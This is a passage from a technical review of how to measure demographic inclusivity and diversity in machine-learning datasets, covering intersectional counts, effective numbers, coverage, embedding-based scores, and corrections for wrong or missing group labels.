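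Neither score depends on the size of the dataset. A dataset of one man and one woman gets the same scores as one with 500 of each, because the formulas use only each group's share and the number of groups present.

Ecologists often correct such formulas for sample size, because they count a few organisms to learn about a whole community. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues leave the corrections out. They argue that a model learns from the records in its training dataset, so the make-up of those records matters more than that of the population they came from, and that a correction could make a small dataset look less biased than it is. This makes sense when an auditor has labels for every record, but an auditor who has labelled only a sample of a huge dataset has the same problem as the ecologists, and will tend to miss rare groups and understate inclusivity.

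### Intersectional cells

Scores for one attribute at a time can be perfect while whole combinations of people are missing. Here is a dataset of 1,000 people:

| | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 500 | 0 |
| Men | 0 | 500 |

If the list has two sexes and two skin tones, a dataset with equal numbers of light-skinned women and dark-skinned men, and no one else, scores 1 on both inclusivity and diversity for sex and for skin tone. A dataset with 250 people in each of the four combinations would get the same scores. But a model trained on the first dataset has no examples of dark-skinned women or light-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru found that the commercial programs they tested misclassified dark-skinned women most often.

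The natural remedy is to treat each cell as a separate subgroup. Two of the four subgroups are then present, so $r$ is 0.5, $v$ is 1 and the product is 0.5. The evenly crossed dataset scores 1. Diversity alone still does not reveal the problem, because empty cells do not affect it.

Some formulas work on cells directly. Hoogstra, Slyman and Sandstede (2025), in *Quantitative metrics for trait and identity distributions*, study two measures that Topaz and others designed for groups of people such as film crews and company boards. The first, intersecting diversity, is based on the chance that two randomly chosen members differ in at least one trait:

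$$\mathcal{D} = \frac{C}{C-1}\left(1 - \sum_{c} p_c^2\right)$$

where $C$ is the number of possible cells and $p_c$ is the share of members in cell $c$. The sum is the chance that both members come from the same cell, if the same person may be chosen twice. The factor in front stretches the result so that it runs from 0 to 1. The formula gives 0.667 for the dataset above and 1 for the evenly crossed one.

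The second measure, shared identity, is the average fraction of traits that two random members have in common. It is 0.5 for both datasets. The result depends only on the shares for each attribute taken separately, so it can't reveal a combination of traits that no member has. A measure that includes several attributes is therefore not necessarily intersectional.

Intersecting diversity can stay high even when many cells are empty, if there are enough cells in total. With 270 cells, a dataset with half of them empty and its records spread evenly over the rest would score 0.996, because two random people are very likely to differ in some way whether there are 135 kinds of people or 270. The measure therefore suits small groups and short lists better than dataset audits. Hoogstra and colleagues give each person only one value per trait to keep their analysis simple. The measure doesn't require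 this, and they acknowledge that a single value is a poor fit for race.

The number of cells grows quickly with each added attribute. Mittal and colleagues' list gives 3 × 9 × 10 = 270 combinations of sex, ethnicity and age, and 1,620 with skin tone. A dataset of 10,000 photographs spread evenly across all 1,620 would have about six in each, and real datasets are much less even. *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (2018) counts the records in a well-known dataset of American census answers. The median group has 14,719 records when people are divided by gender, 5,195 when nationality is added, and 172 when race is added as well.

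Equal counts in every cell are also a questionable goal, because some combinations of attributes are rare in real life. Few people who describe themselves as White have the darkest of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, and a dataset that lacks them isn't obviously defective. A better approach is to choose two or three attributes that plausibly interact in the intended use, such as sex and skin tone for a face dataset, and publish the full table of counts. With three sex categories and six skin types, the table has only 18 cells.

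When there are too many pairs of attributes to print, Cramér's V can help the auditor choose among them. It measures the association between two sets of categories, from 0 for none to 1 for the strongest possible association. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues recommend it mainly for the link between a subgroup and the answer a model has to learn, but note that it also works between two demographic attributes. For sex and skin tone, V is 1 in the dataset above and 0 in the evenly crossed one. The auditor should look at the cells when V is high. When V is 0, each cell's share is the product of the two single shares, so a separate table would add little.

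### Other measures on the same counts

Several other measures use the same counts as $r$ and $v$. The following table applies them to five small datasets, using the three-category list for sex. The distance column uses target shares of 49.5% men, 49.5% women and 1% other. The last column shows how many of the three groups have at least 30 records.

| Men / women / other | $r$ | $v$ | $r \times v$ | Effective number | Smallest ÷ largest | Distance from target | Groups with 30 or more |
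|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 / 500 / 0 | 0.667 | 1.000 | 0.667 | 2.00 | 0 | 0.010 | 2 |
| 500 / 500 / 1 | 1.000 | 0.637 | 0.637 | 2.01 | 0.002 | 0.009 | 2 |
| 500 / 500 / 30 | 1.000 | 0.732 | 0.732 | 2.24 | 0.060 | 0.019 | 3 |
| 900 / 100 / 0 | 0.667 | 0.469 | 0.313 | 1.38 | 0 | 0.405 | 2 |
| 5 / 5 / 0 | 0.667 | 1.000 | 0.667 | 2.00 | 0 | 0.010 | 0 |

#### The effective number of groups

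Ecologists call this measure the effective number of species. It is the number of equal-sized groups that would have the same entropy as the dataset:

$$N = \exp\left(-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j\right)$$

A dataset of 900 men and 100 women has an effective number of 1.38, which is closer to 1, the value for a single-sex dataset, than to 2, the value for an even split. The effective number is 1 whenever only one group is present, so it avoids the division by zero. Adding one person from a missing group raises it slightly.

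Dividing the effective number by the length of the subgroup list gives a good substitute for $r \times v$. The two scores are identical when the groups present are all the same size, so both are 0.667 for the 500 men and 500 women. Adding one person in the third category raises the substitute to 0.671, whereas it lowers $r \times v$ to 0.637. In the ethnicity example, the five token members raise the substitute from 0.444 to 0.459, which is much more reasonable than the increase in $r \times v$ to 0.646.

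The effective number also behaves better than the diversity score when groups are subdivided. Suppose an auditor takes a dataset divided 90% to 10% and splits each group into two equal halves, giving shares of 45%, 45%, 5% and 5%. The effective number doubles, from 1.38 to 2.77, while the diversity score rises from 0.47 to 0.73, as if the dataset had become much more balanced. The doubling is an example of the replication principle, which *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) proves for a family of effective numbers.

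Whether this is a fault depends on what evenness should mean. According to *A consumer's guide to evenness indices*, the most important requirement is that an evenness index be independent of the number of species. $v$ fails this requirement when tested by splitting groups. Jost (2010), in *The Relation between Evenness and Diversity*, replies that a measure of relative evenness, which compares a dataset with the most even one possible for its number of groups, cannot and should not stay the same under replication. On this view, $v$ is a legitimate measure but must be interpreted carefully.

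Jost's figures show how this affects comparisons between attributes. If the effective number is half the number of groups present, $v$ is 0.5 with four groups, 0.67 with eight and 0.75 with sixteen. A dataset can therefore have a higher diversity score for age than for skin tone just because it has more age bands. Auditors should compare $v$ only between datasets that have the same number of groups for an attribute. For all other comparisons, they should use the effective number divided by the number of groups.

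Other effective numbers give more or less weight to rare groups, depending on a parameter called the order, written $q$. Order 0 is the number of groups present, and order 1 is the formula above. Order 2 is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares, and infinite order is 1 divided by the largest group's share. For the dataset with one person in the third category, orders 0, 1, 2 and infinity give 3, 2.01, 2.004 and 2.002. Order 1 is a reasonable default for an audit because it responds to small groups without counting a group of one person as much as a large group.

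Dominguez-Catena and colleagues tested these and other measures on 20 facial expression datasets, covering age, race, gender and expression. Most measures agreed closely on how the datasets ranked. The two exceptions were the plain count of groups, which a single record can change, and the ratio of the smallest group to the largest. Without them, the average rank correlation was 0.88. The researchers recommend reporting the effective number together with an evenness measure such as $v$. For a quick check, they suggest the share of the largest group, which is easy to explain and ranked the datasets much as the effective number did.

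This agreement is reassuring for ranking existing datasets, but less so for setting targets, because dataset creators who aim for a target score may find the cases where the formulas disagree, such as the one with five token members.

#### The smallest group divided by the largest

This ratio is 1 when all groups are equal in size and 0 when any listed group is missing. In *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025) call it "diversity" and compute it over cells that combine age, race and gender. Their inclusivity score is the average of $r$ over the same three attributes. The shared terms could easily mislead a reader who compares audits. For the dataset of light-skinned women and dark-skinned men, the diversity score of Mittal and colleagues is 1 on each attribute, while the ratio over cells is 0.

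The ratio is very strict. In the table, it is 0 for both the dataset of 500 men and 500 women and the much less balanced one of 900 men and 100 women, because both lack the third category. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues found that the ratio was close to 0 for most of their datasets when an attribute had more than two groups. If an auditor computes the ratio only over the groups present, a dataset with a single group scores a perfect 1, since its smallest group is also its largest.

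Bahiru and colleagues' BalancedFace dataset shows how hard it is to satisfy the strict version. They designed it to have equal shares in 189 cells, although the subgroups they list give 270. They couldn't find data for the "other" gender, so the ratio over all 270 cells would be 0. Since they report a large improvement in this score, they must have left out at least some of the empty cells. An auditor who uses the ratio has to publish the list of cells it includes.

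The ratio of the smallest group's size to the largest's works best for a short list of groups that should all be present, such as the two sexes in a dataset of adult X-rays, or as a check on a dataset built to be balanced. In these cases, a ratio of 0.8 is easy to interpret because it means the smallest group is 80% of the size of the largest.

#### Distance from the target shares

For any target other than equal shares, the auditor can use the distance $D$ introduced earlier. The target could be the age distribution of a country or the make-up of another dataset, so the auditor can also use $D$ to check whether a training dataset resembles a test dataset, or the people who later use the model. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar use $1 - D$ as a similarity score, which is 1 for a perfect match. They borrowed it from ecologists and from archaeologists, who use it to compare the mix of artefacts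 at different sites.

With equal shares as the target, a dataset of 500 men and 500 women has a distance of 0.333 from a perfect match, because the target puts a third of the records in the third category. With the more realistic target in the table, the distance is 0.010. Adding 30 people in the third category increases it to 0.019, because they make up 2.9% of the dataset and the target is 1%. This increase is correct if the aim is to match a population, but it would be a bad reason to exclude those people.

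The distance is not very sensitive to small groups. If a group that makes up 1% of the target is absent, the distance rises by only 0.01, the same as if men and women were each one percentage point away from their targets. It is safer to report the distance together with a measure calculated separately for each group.

#### Minimum-count coverage

Coverage measures whether each group has at least a certain number of records. Unlike the previous measures, it can therefore distinguish 10 people from 1,000. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) extends coverage to combinations of attributes.

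They call a combination of attribute values a pattern, and a pattern can leave any attribute unspecified. "Women over 70 with skin type VI" and "people over 70" are both patterns. In the list of Mittal and colleagues, sex has three values, ethnicity nine, skin tone six, and age ten. Each attribute can also be left unspecified, so there are 4 × 10 × 7 × 11 = 3,080 patterns, including the one that specifies nothing and matches everybody.

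Asudeh and colleagues report only the most general gaps, which they call maximal uncovered patterns, because a dataset with too few people over 70 must also have too few women over 70 and too few Indian women over 70. The single entry "people over 70" then stands for 280 patterns. For the dataset of light-skinned women and dark-skinned men, the method would list two gaps, light-skinned men and dark-skinned women. Someone who knows the subject then removes combinations that are impossible or don't matter.

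They also look for the smallest set of new records that would close the gaps. This set can be much smaller than the sum of the shortfalls, because one record may count towards several groups. If a dataset had no older women, no dark-skinned women and no older dark-skinned people, adding 30 older dark-skinned women would bring all three groups up to a minimum of 30.

Choosing the minimum is difficult. Asudeh and colleagues mention a rule of thumb of about 30 examples, and advice from the survey literature to have 20 to 50 in each minor subgroup. They write that their own experiments, which included a dataset of criminal records, suggested similar numbers. They warn that inadequate representation in that dataset might lead a model to predict that every widowed Hispanic woman is very likely to reoffend. But these datasets are tables with a few columns. A model trained on photographs has far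 more to learn about each group, so 30 faces may be far too few. An auditor could train the model on increasing numbers of examples from one group and see where its accuracy levels off, though this goes beyond an audit of the dataset alone.

Coverage is best for checking whether each group has enough examples and for finding gaps across several attributes. It doesn't measure balance, so a dataset with a million men and 30 women passes. For most audits, a table of counts, the effective number and a list of uncovered groups would probably be more informative than $r \times v$. The distance is worth adding when there is a definite population to match. Auditors who need to compare their results with Mittal and colleagues' can compute $r$ and $v$ from the same counts.

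### Diversity measured without categories

The scores above treat the members of a subgroup as interchangeable. *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025) questions this assumption for face recognition. Instead of giving each person one ethnic label, it uses a model to estimate how strongly each image belongs to each ethnic group, then combines these estimates into a score for each person and each group. In experiments with different ways of selecting people, having equal numbers of people per group did not make a dataset balanced by these scores. The result depends on the model that produces the estimates, but two groups of 500 can still differ greatly in how much variety they contain.

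Embedding-based measures go further and drop the categories. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for an image or a text, such that similar items get similar lists. The best-known measure of this kind is one that Friedman and Dieng proposed in *The Vendi Score* (2022). It needs only the items themselves and a rule, chosen by the user, for how similar any two of them are. The steps are:

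1. Compute the similarity of every pair of items and arrange the results in a square table.
2. Divide the table by the number of items and find its eigenvalues, a set of numbers that add up to 1 and reflect how the items cluster.
3. Put the eigenvalues into the formula for the effective number, in place of the shares.

The Vendi Score is an effective number of distinct items. If the similarity rule treats two people of the same sex as identical and two people of different sexes as having nothing in common, the eigenvalues are the shares of men and women, and the score for 500 of each is 2. With any other rule, the score measures something other than the balance of men and women. If the rule compares whole images, a thousand photographs of men in varied places and lighting could easily score higher than photographs of 500 men and 500 women against the same white wall. An auditor therefore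 can't use a score for image variety to determine who is represented in the dataset.

In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested how well such measures track three parts of diversity: variety (the number of categories), balance (how evenly the items are spread over them) and disparity (how different the categories are from one another). Variety corresponds to the inclusivity score and balance to the diversity score. For each part, the researchers built sequences of five datasets in which only that part changed, first from simulated points and then from Wikipedia sentences on known topics, and checked whether 21 measures put the datasets in the right order.

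None of the measures responded to just one part of diversity, so an auditor can't tell from a rise in the score whether a dataset has gained new groups or become more even. The average distance between pairs of items, one of the most popular measures, did worse than several others, including the Vendi Score. Results also varied with the embedding model, and a model designed to capture writing style couldn't detect differences in topic. These tests used text, so the ranking of the measures may not hold for faces. The choice of embedding model probably matters for faces too, since a model that mainly encodes background and pose would be little help in measuring demographic variety.

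The inclusivity and diversity scores do not account for disparity; they treat every pair of subgroups as equally different. Ecologists now often allow for how closely species are related, but Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar consider it nearly impossible to assign disparity values to demographic groups. This would require deciding, for instance, whether East Asian people are "more different" from Indian people than from White people, and it is hard to see what evidence could settle that.

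Embedding-based measures can still be useful after the auditor has counted the groups, particularly for finding repetition within a group. The earlier example dataset has two photographs of each of 250 men and 100 of each of five women, so its diversity score for sex is 1 if the auditor counts photographs. If a face recognition model rated photographs of the same person as identical and photographs of different people as unrelated, the Vendi Score would be 250 for the men and 5 for the women. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the measure to other orders and recommends infinite order for detecting duplicates.

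The comparison is only fair if the embedding model works equally well for both groups. If it places dark-skinned faces closer together than light-skinned ones, for example because it was trained on fewer of them, the measured variety among dark-skinned people will be too low. An auditor can check for this using a set of photographs with the same number of people in each group and the same number of photographs per person.

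## Allowing for label errors and missing labels in the counts

The formulas for inclusivity and diversity treat every count as correct. In real datasets, some people have the wrong subgroup label and others have none, and both problems change the scores.

### How wrong labels change the scores

Suppose a dataset shows 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 (10%) belong to a minority. A classifier finds 80% of the minority, or 800 people, and wrongly adds 5% of the majority, or 450. It therefore labels 1,250 people as members of the minority, so the observed share is 12.5%. The diversity score is 0.54 when it should be 0.47.

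If the minority is absent, the same classifier still labels 5% of the people, or 500, as belonging to it. With two groups on the list, the inclusivity score is then 1 when it should be 0.5. Requiring at least 30 records per group doesn't help, because the 500 mislabeled people exceed that minimum.

The size and direction of the error depend on the true share:

| True minority share | Observed share | True diversity score | Observed diversity score |
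|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0 | 0.29 |
| 5% | 8.75% | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| 10% | 12.5% | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 42.5% | 1.00 | 0.98 |

At 20%, the observed share is exactly right because the classifier misses 400 minority members and wrongly adds 400 other people. Damke and Hüllermeier (2025) note in *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* that a poor classifier can give correct totals if its errors cancel, while a good one can give wrong totals. In the 10% case, the classifier labels 93.5% of people correctly, but 36% of those it places in the minority don't belong there.

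Errors can also make a dataset look less diverse than it is. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) guessed the race of 1.85 million North Carolina voters from their names and addresses, then compared the guesses with the voters' own answers. They guessed correctly for 81% of all voters but only 65% of Black voters. In the guesses, the share of Black voters was 20.5% instead of 23.4%, and the share of White voters was 70.6% instead of 66.9%. Across the study's five groups, the diversity score is 0.58 with the voters' own answers and 0.54 with the guesses.

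### Correcting the shares

An auditor who knows the classifier's error rates can work backwards from the observed share to the true one. Let $p$ be the true share of the minority, $t$ the true positive rate (here 80%) and $f$ the false positive rate (here 5%). The observed share $q$ is the sum of the correct and the false labels:

$$q = t\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{q - f}{t - f} = \frac{0.125 - 0.05}{0.80 - 0.05} = 0.10$$

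When the minority is absent, the observed share equals the false positive rate, so the formula correctly gives 0.

The correction is usually named after Rogan and Gladen, who presented it for medical tests in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). Damke and Hüllermeier trace it back to at least 1966. Researchers have since applied it to many other kinds of label, such as the positive and negative opinions counted in *Cross-Lingual Sentiment Quantification* (2019).

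With several groups, a confusion matrix takes the place of the two rates. Suppose the matrix for groups A, B and C is as follows, with each column showing how the classifier labels the members of one group:

| Label | Members of A | Members of B | Members of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| B | 5% | 80% | 20% |
| C | 5% | 10% | 70% |

If the true shares are 70%, 20% and 10%, the share of people labelled A is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 66%. The same calculation for the other rows gives 21.5% for B and 12.5% for C. An auditor who knows only the confusion matrix $\mathbf{C}$ and the observed shares $\mathbf{q}$ can recover the true shares $\mathbf{p}$ by solving three equations with three unknowns, which gives $\mathbf{p} = \mathbf{C}^{-1}\mathbf{q}$. Putting the corrected shares into the diversity formula gives 0.73, compared with 0.79 before correction.

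The correction fixes only the totals. It can't identify which 450 of the 1,250 people in the first example are false members, so anyone who uses the individual labels, for instance to select a balanced subset, still has all the errors.

### When the correction fails

The correction is accurate only if the error rates are, and auditors often take these from other data. Suppose the classifier's false positive rate is 5% on the dataset under audit, but the auditor uses a rate of 10% from a published test. The corrected share is then 3.6%, whereas the true rate would give 10%. With a published rate of 2%, the corrected share is 13.5%. If the published rate is higher than the observed share, the result is negative, and auditors usually replace it with 0.

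Damke and Hüllermeier state that the method allows the two datasets to contain different proportions of each group, but assumes that the members of a group look alike in both. This often isn't true of photographs, as Elobaid's tests on two versions of the same dataset showed. Guesses from names and addresses have the same weakness. Xin and colleagues found that the errors in these guesses varied with the racial make-up of the neighbourhood. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) points out that checking more records narrows the margin of error but doesn't remove the need to assume that the error rates carry over from one dataset to the other.

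If error rates differ between groups, merging those groups can make the corrected counts wrong. For example, a classifier might wrongly label 8% of Latino people and 2% of East Asian people as Middle Eastern. In a test sample with equal numbers of both, the false positive rate is 5%. If the dataset under audit is 10% Middle Eastern and the rest is nine-tenths Latino and one-tenth East Asian, its false positive rate is 7.4%. Correcting with the 5% rate then gives a Middle Eastern share of 12.9% instead of 10%. The full confusion matrix avoids this error because it keeps a separate rate for each group. For intersectional cells, the auditor needs a separate rate for each combination, such as dark-skinned women and light-skinned women if a gender classifier errs more often on the former.

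The correction is also unreliable when the classifier can barely tell the groups apart. Suppose the true minority share is 10%, and the classifier labels 55% of the minority and 45% of the majority as minority, giving an observed share of 46%. If the auditor's estimate of the false positive rate is one percentage point too high, the corrected share drops from 10% to 0. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that this happens because the formula divides by the difference between the two rates. If the rates are equal, as they are for a model that gives everyone the same skin type, the formula has no answer. With several groups, the corrected shares can also fall below 0 or above 1. Damke and Hüllermeier instead search for the valid set of shares that best fits the observed ones.

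Very rare groups are hard to count even with a good classifier. If a group makes up 0.1% of 10,000 people, it has 10 members, and a false positive rate of 1% adds about 100 false ones. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which counts mentions of pregnancy in police reports of car crashes, warns that the corrected count becomes meaningless in such cases. It instead applies the correction only to reports picked out by a first screen, 78% of which were true cases, and separately estimates how many true cases the screen missed.

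Finally, the corrected share measures only what the reference labels measure, so it can change with the choice of reference labels. *AraCrypto-ML* (2026) used a model to sort Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency by purpose, and the model marked 23.3% as educational. The corrected figure was 19.5% with the study's main reference labels, 12.7% with one annotator's labels and 24.0% with another's. Similarly, ethnicity labels corrected against annotators' judgements still describe only perceived ethnicity.

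### Attaching an interval to a score

An auditor estimates error rates from a sample, so the corrected share has a margin of error. A simulation method called the bootstrap shows how large it is. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a version for this correction, which works as follows for a dataset audit:

1. Draw a new true positive rate and a new false positive rate at random, from the values that samples of the same size would produce.
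2. Draw a new set of records from the dataset, allowing repeats, and compute the observed share. If people appear in several photographs, draw people instead of photographs.
3. Apply the correction, replace any negative share with 0, and compute the score.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Suppose the auditor checks 100 members of the minority and 100 of the majority, and finds that the classifier labelled 80 of the minority members and 5 of the majority members as minority. The corrected minority share is 10%, with an interval from about 4% to 15%. The diversity score is 0.47, with an interval from about 0.24 to 0.60, which is too wide to rank most pairs of datasets. With 1,000 people from each group, the intervals shrink to about 8% to 12% for the share and 0.41 to 0.53 for the score.

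Most of the uncertainty here comes from the false positive rate, because it applies to the 90% of people in the majority, so it makes sense to check more people from the majority than from the minority. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the same correction for models that grade other models' answers, and proposes a way to divide the checks to make the interval as short as possible.

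The bootstrap understates uncertainty when the auditor finds no errors. If none of 100 people from the majority has a wrong label, every simulated false positive rate is 0, and the interval includes no uncertainty about that rate. The true rate could easily be 2%, which would matter a great deal for a small group. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* instead uses a Bayesian calculation that allows for errors the sample missed.

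The method in *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch, 2025) uses the probability that a classifier gives for each record instead of only its final label. In the paper's tests on two-group problems, it gave narrower intervals than existing methods when the classifier was good and the checked sample was large compared with the dataset. The method still requires the classifier to behave the same way on the checked sample and the dataset.

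An auditor who can check records from the dataset itself can use a simpler method, checking 100 people labelled as minority and 100 labelled as majority. On average, 64 of the first hundred and about 2 of the second will really belong to the minority. Weighting these rates by the size of each labelled group gives a minority share of 0.125 × 0.64 + 0.875 × 0.023, or 10%. The margin of error is about 3 percentage points, roughly half as wide as before for the same number of checks, and the auditor doesn't have to assume that error rates from other data apply to this dataset.

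Inclusivity needs a different kind of check, because one real member is enough to show that a group is present. In the example with no minority, the corrected share is 0, but with only 200 checks the interval runs to about 5%, or 500 people. Checking some of the 500 people whom the classifier labelled as minority works better. If none of 60 chosen at random belongs to the group, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 25 of the 500 do. Since the classifier finds 80% of members, the whole dataset probably has no more than about 30 members.

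### The error-aware tests of Lafargue and colleagues

In *Fairness is in the details*, Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025) change the statistical tests used to decide whether a dataset is biased, instead of correcting the shares. They tried the tests on 10,000 computer-generated faces from a commercial collection and on 1,500 photographs from CelebA, a large dataset of celebrities. Three people who weren't skin experts labelled every face by gender and Fitzpatrick skin type, with types III and IV merged because they were hard to tell apart.

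The researchers then trained a classifier on some of the skin type labels. It was right for 76% of the generated faces but at most 65% of the celebrities. They used an existing program, FairFace, for gender and age.

The *parity test* asks whether a subgroup's share matches a target, such as half for each gender or the world's population for age and skin type:

1. Measure how often the classifier is right about whether someone belongs to the subgroup. Call this its accuracy.
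2. Pick labels at random to replace, in proportion to the error rate. If accuracy is 76%, replace 24% of them.
3. Fill the gaps with random values drawn from the target. For gender, this amounts to tossing a coin.
4. Test whether the resulting share differs from the target, using three standard statistical tests.
5. Repeat with new random replacements, take the median result of each test, and go with the majority of the three.

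The *equal representation test* asks whether men and women in the dataset have the same mix of ages or skin types:

1. Measure the precision of the gender labels, and swap a matching share of them at random between men and women.
2. Measure the accuracy of the age or skin type labels separately for each gender.
3. Replace a share of those labels, in proportion to the error rate, with labels drawn at random from the hand-labelled people of the same gender.
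4. Compare men with women using the same three tests, and combine repeated runs as before.

Both procedures changed many verdicts. In 135 parity tests, the error-aware version found no significant difference from the target 20 times, and the ordinary version 6 times. In the equal representation test, 88 of 126 verdicts changed, and 84 of those became more lenient.

Lafargue and colleagues acknowledge that their equal representation test leans towards finding no bias. They write that avoiding too many false alarms, which could discourage people from using the tool, mattered more to them than catching every case of bias. That is a reasonable aim for a first screening tool, but a poor one for an audit meant to reveal missing groups.

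The parity test also makes a dataset look more balanced than it is. Suppose 70% of the people in a dataset are men, and the classifier is right 76% of the time for both sexes. It labels 60.4% of the people as men, so its errors already make the dataset look more balanced. Replacing 24% of the labels with coin tosses lowers the share to 57.9%, closer still to half. Applying the Rogan-Gladen correction to the 60.4% recovers the true 70%.

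Allowing for label errors made a large difference to the results for infants. Children aged 0 to 2 make up about 2% of the world's population but only 0.3% of the generated faces, and there were practically none among the celebrities. The ordinary tests mostly flagged this shortage, but the error-aware parity test did not flag it at any sample size in either dataset.

A corrected share with an interval would be more useful than a test for most audits because it shows how large a shortage might be. A test gives only a yes-or-no result, which depends heavily on the number of records.

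### People with no label

*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) lists common reasons for missing labels: the organisation never collected them, people declined to give them, or the records are inconsistent. People who decline often differ from those who answer. In an example from *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (Lamy, Zhong and colleagues, 2019), patients with no earlier illness are happy to report that, while some who have had one leave the question blank.

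Labels can also go missing when someone prepares the data. In a public collection of neck scans, 13 scans had no age, and *False Confidence* (Juni, Feragen and Parikh, 2026) confirmed that all 13 came from patients over 89. American privacy rules treat such ages as identifying, which is probably why they were missing. An auditor who dropped scans without an age would remove the oldest patients.

Dropping people with unknown labels is nonetheless common. For example, *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) left them out of one of its analyses of a medical insurance tool. This does little harm if labels are missing at random. But suppose 40% of a minority and 10% of the majority decline to answer. In a dataset of 100 minority and 900 majority members, the auditor then has labels for 60 minority and 810 majority members, and the labels of the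 other 130 people are unknown.

| Treatment of the 130 unknown people | Minority share | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| True answer, if everyone had a label | 10.0% | 0.47 |
| Drop them | 6.9% | 0.36 |
| Give them all the most common label | 6.0% | 0.33 |
| Count "unknown" as a third group | 6.0% | 0.55 |

Filling in missing labels in proportion to the known ones gives the same 6.9% as dropping the people whose labels are missing. Counting "unknown" as a group is the most misleading choice, because the score rises when more people refuse to answer. The inclusivity score then also includes a group that no one belongs to.

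An auditor who doesn't know why labels are missing can still report limits. If all 130 unlabeled people belong to the majority, the minority's share is 6%, and if they all belong to the minority, it is 19%. The diversity score is therefore between 0.33 and 0.70. The range is wide, but it doesn't depend on any assumption about who declined. To narrow it, the auditor could contact some of those who didn't answer, or have annotators label their photographs and report that part of the count as apparent.

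Tomar proposes nine things that a fairness audit should disclose when demographic data is incomplete. They are for audits that compare several ways of making a model fairer and recommend one:

- **What the audit compared:** every method it considered, the rule for choosing among them, and any methods that gave identical predictions.
- **How to judge the results:** how much they change when someone reruns the audit with complete labels, how many labels were available and how many records were unknown, and whether labels were missing at random or more often for some groups.
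- **Who bears the cost:** the gaps between intersectional groups, the accuracy for the worst-off group, and which group that is and how often it changes between runs.

A dataset audit should also report the number of unknown records and the pattern of missing labels for each attribute, and say how the scores treat people whose labels are unknown. New York City has a similar requirement for hiring software. According to Tomar, bias audits there must publish the number of people whose category is unknown. The city's rules also let auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. In a dataset audit, this would hide many of the groups most likely to be missing.

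Tomar tested the effect of missing labels on four prediction tasks that use American census data. Hiding labels changed the recommended method in 37% of comparisons, but rerunning the audit with complete labels and a different random seed changed it in 54%. Tomar hid labels only from the methods under comparison and used the complete set to measure the results, so these findings don't show that missing labels are harmless to a head count.

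Wrong group labels may do more damage than missing ones when developers use the labels to train a fairer model. In an experiment on CelebA, *FairSplit* (2026) reduced the difference between two groups' rates of positive predictions from 52.8 to 21.8 percentage points with 10% of the group labels missing, and to 28.0 with 30% missing. With 10% of the labels wrong, the difference was 28.3, and with 30% wrong, there was no improvement. The missing and wrong labels were random in this experiment, but the result still gives dataset creators a reason to leave a doubtful label blank instead of guessing.

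### How errors in group labels distort performance gaps

Errors in demographic labels also affect anyone who later tests a model for fairness. Each labelled group then contains some members of the other, so the two look more alike than they are. Lamy and colleagues show that with random errors,

$$\text{measured gap} = \text{true gap} \times (1 - \alpha - \beta)$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of people labelled as minority who belong to the majority, and $\beta$ is the share of people labelled as majority who belong to the minority. In the first example, $\alpha$ is 450/1,250, or 36%, and $\beta$ is 200/8,750, or 2.3%. If a model is wrong for 30% of the minority and 10% of the majority, the true gap is 20 percentage points, but the measured gap is only 12.3. An auditor who knows $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can divide by 0.617 to recover the true gap.

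This works only if, within each group, the labelling errors are unrelated to the model's mistakes. Xin and colleagues show what can happen otherwise. They gave each voter the average monthly car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and gender in the same postcode area. When voters were grouped by the race they reported, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 higher than White voters'. Mislabelling mixes the groups, which should have reduced the gap to $1.71, but the gap was $3.42 when race was guessed from names and addresses. A likely reason is that the method tends to label people as Black if they live in mostly Black areas, and premiums also depend on the area.

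High precision in the group labels isn't enough. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) examines language-model labels in LinkedIn data and finds that the people the labels missed were paid more than those they caught. The missed people accounted for all of the bias in the estimated effect on pay, and a larger dataset wouldn't have reduced that bias. An auditor should therefore check whether people with wrong labels differ in the outcome that the audit measures.

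### Errors in the answers a model learns

A dataset also contains *target labels*, the answers a model has to learn, such as a diagnosis. Errors in these labels can distort a performance gap even if every demographic label is right, and correcting the group shares does not fix these errors.

*Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (Adebayo, Hall and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of errors in target labels, such as whether someone had a high income. Lafargue and colleagues cite it as a reason to allow for errors in sex, age and skin type, but the study left group labels unchanged. It found that errors in either the training or the test data affected results for the smallest group more than for the largest. In one income task, flipping 10% of the test labels caused a change of at least 20% in a measure of how well the model's confidence matched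 its accuracy.

In their study of neck scans, Juni and colleagues separated the two kinds of error. They trained a model to outline the vertebrae and discs in MRI scans, and tested it on 76 scans for which experts had drawn the correct outlines. They then scored the same predictions against outlines from a second model, which had been trained on expert outlines of other scans. The patients, their demographic labels and the predictions stayed the same, so only the target labels could change the result.

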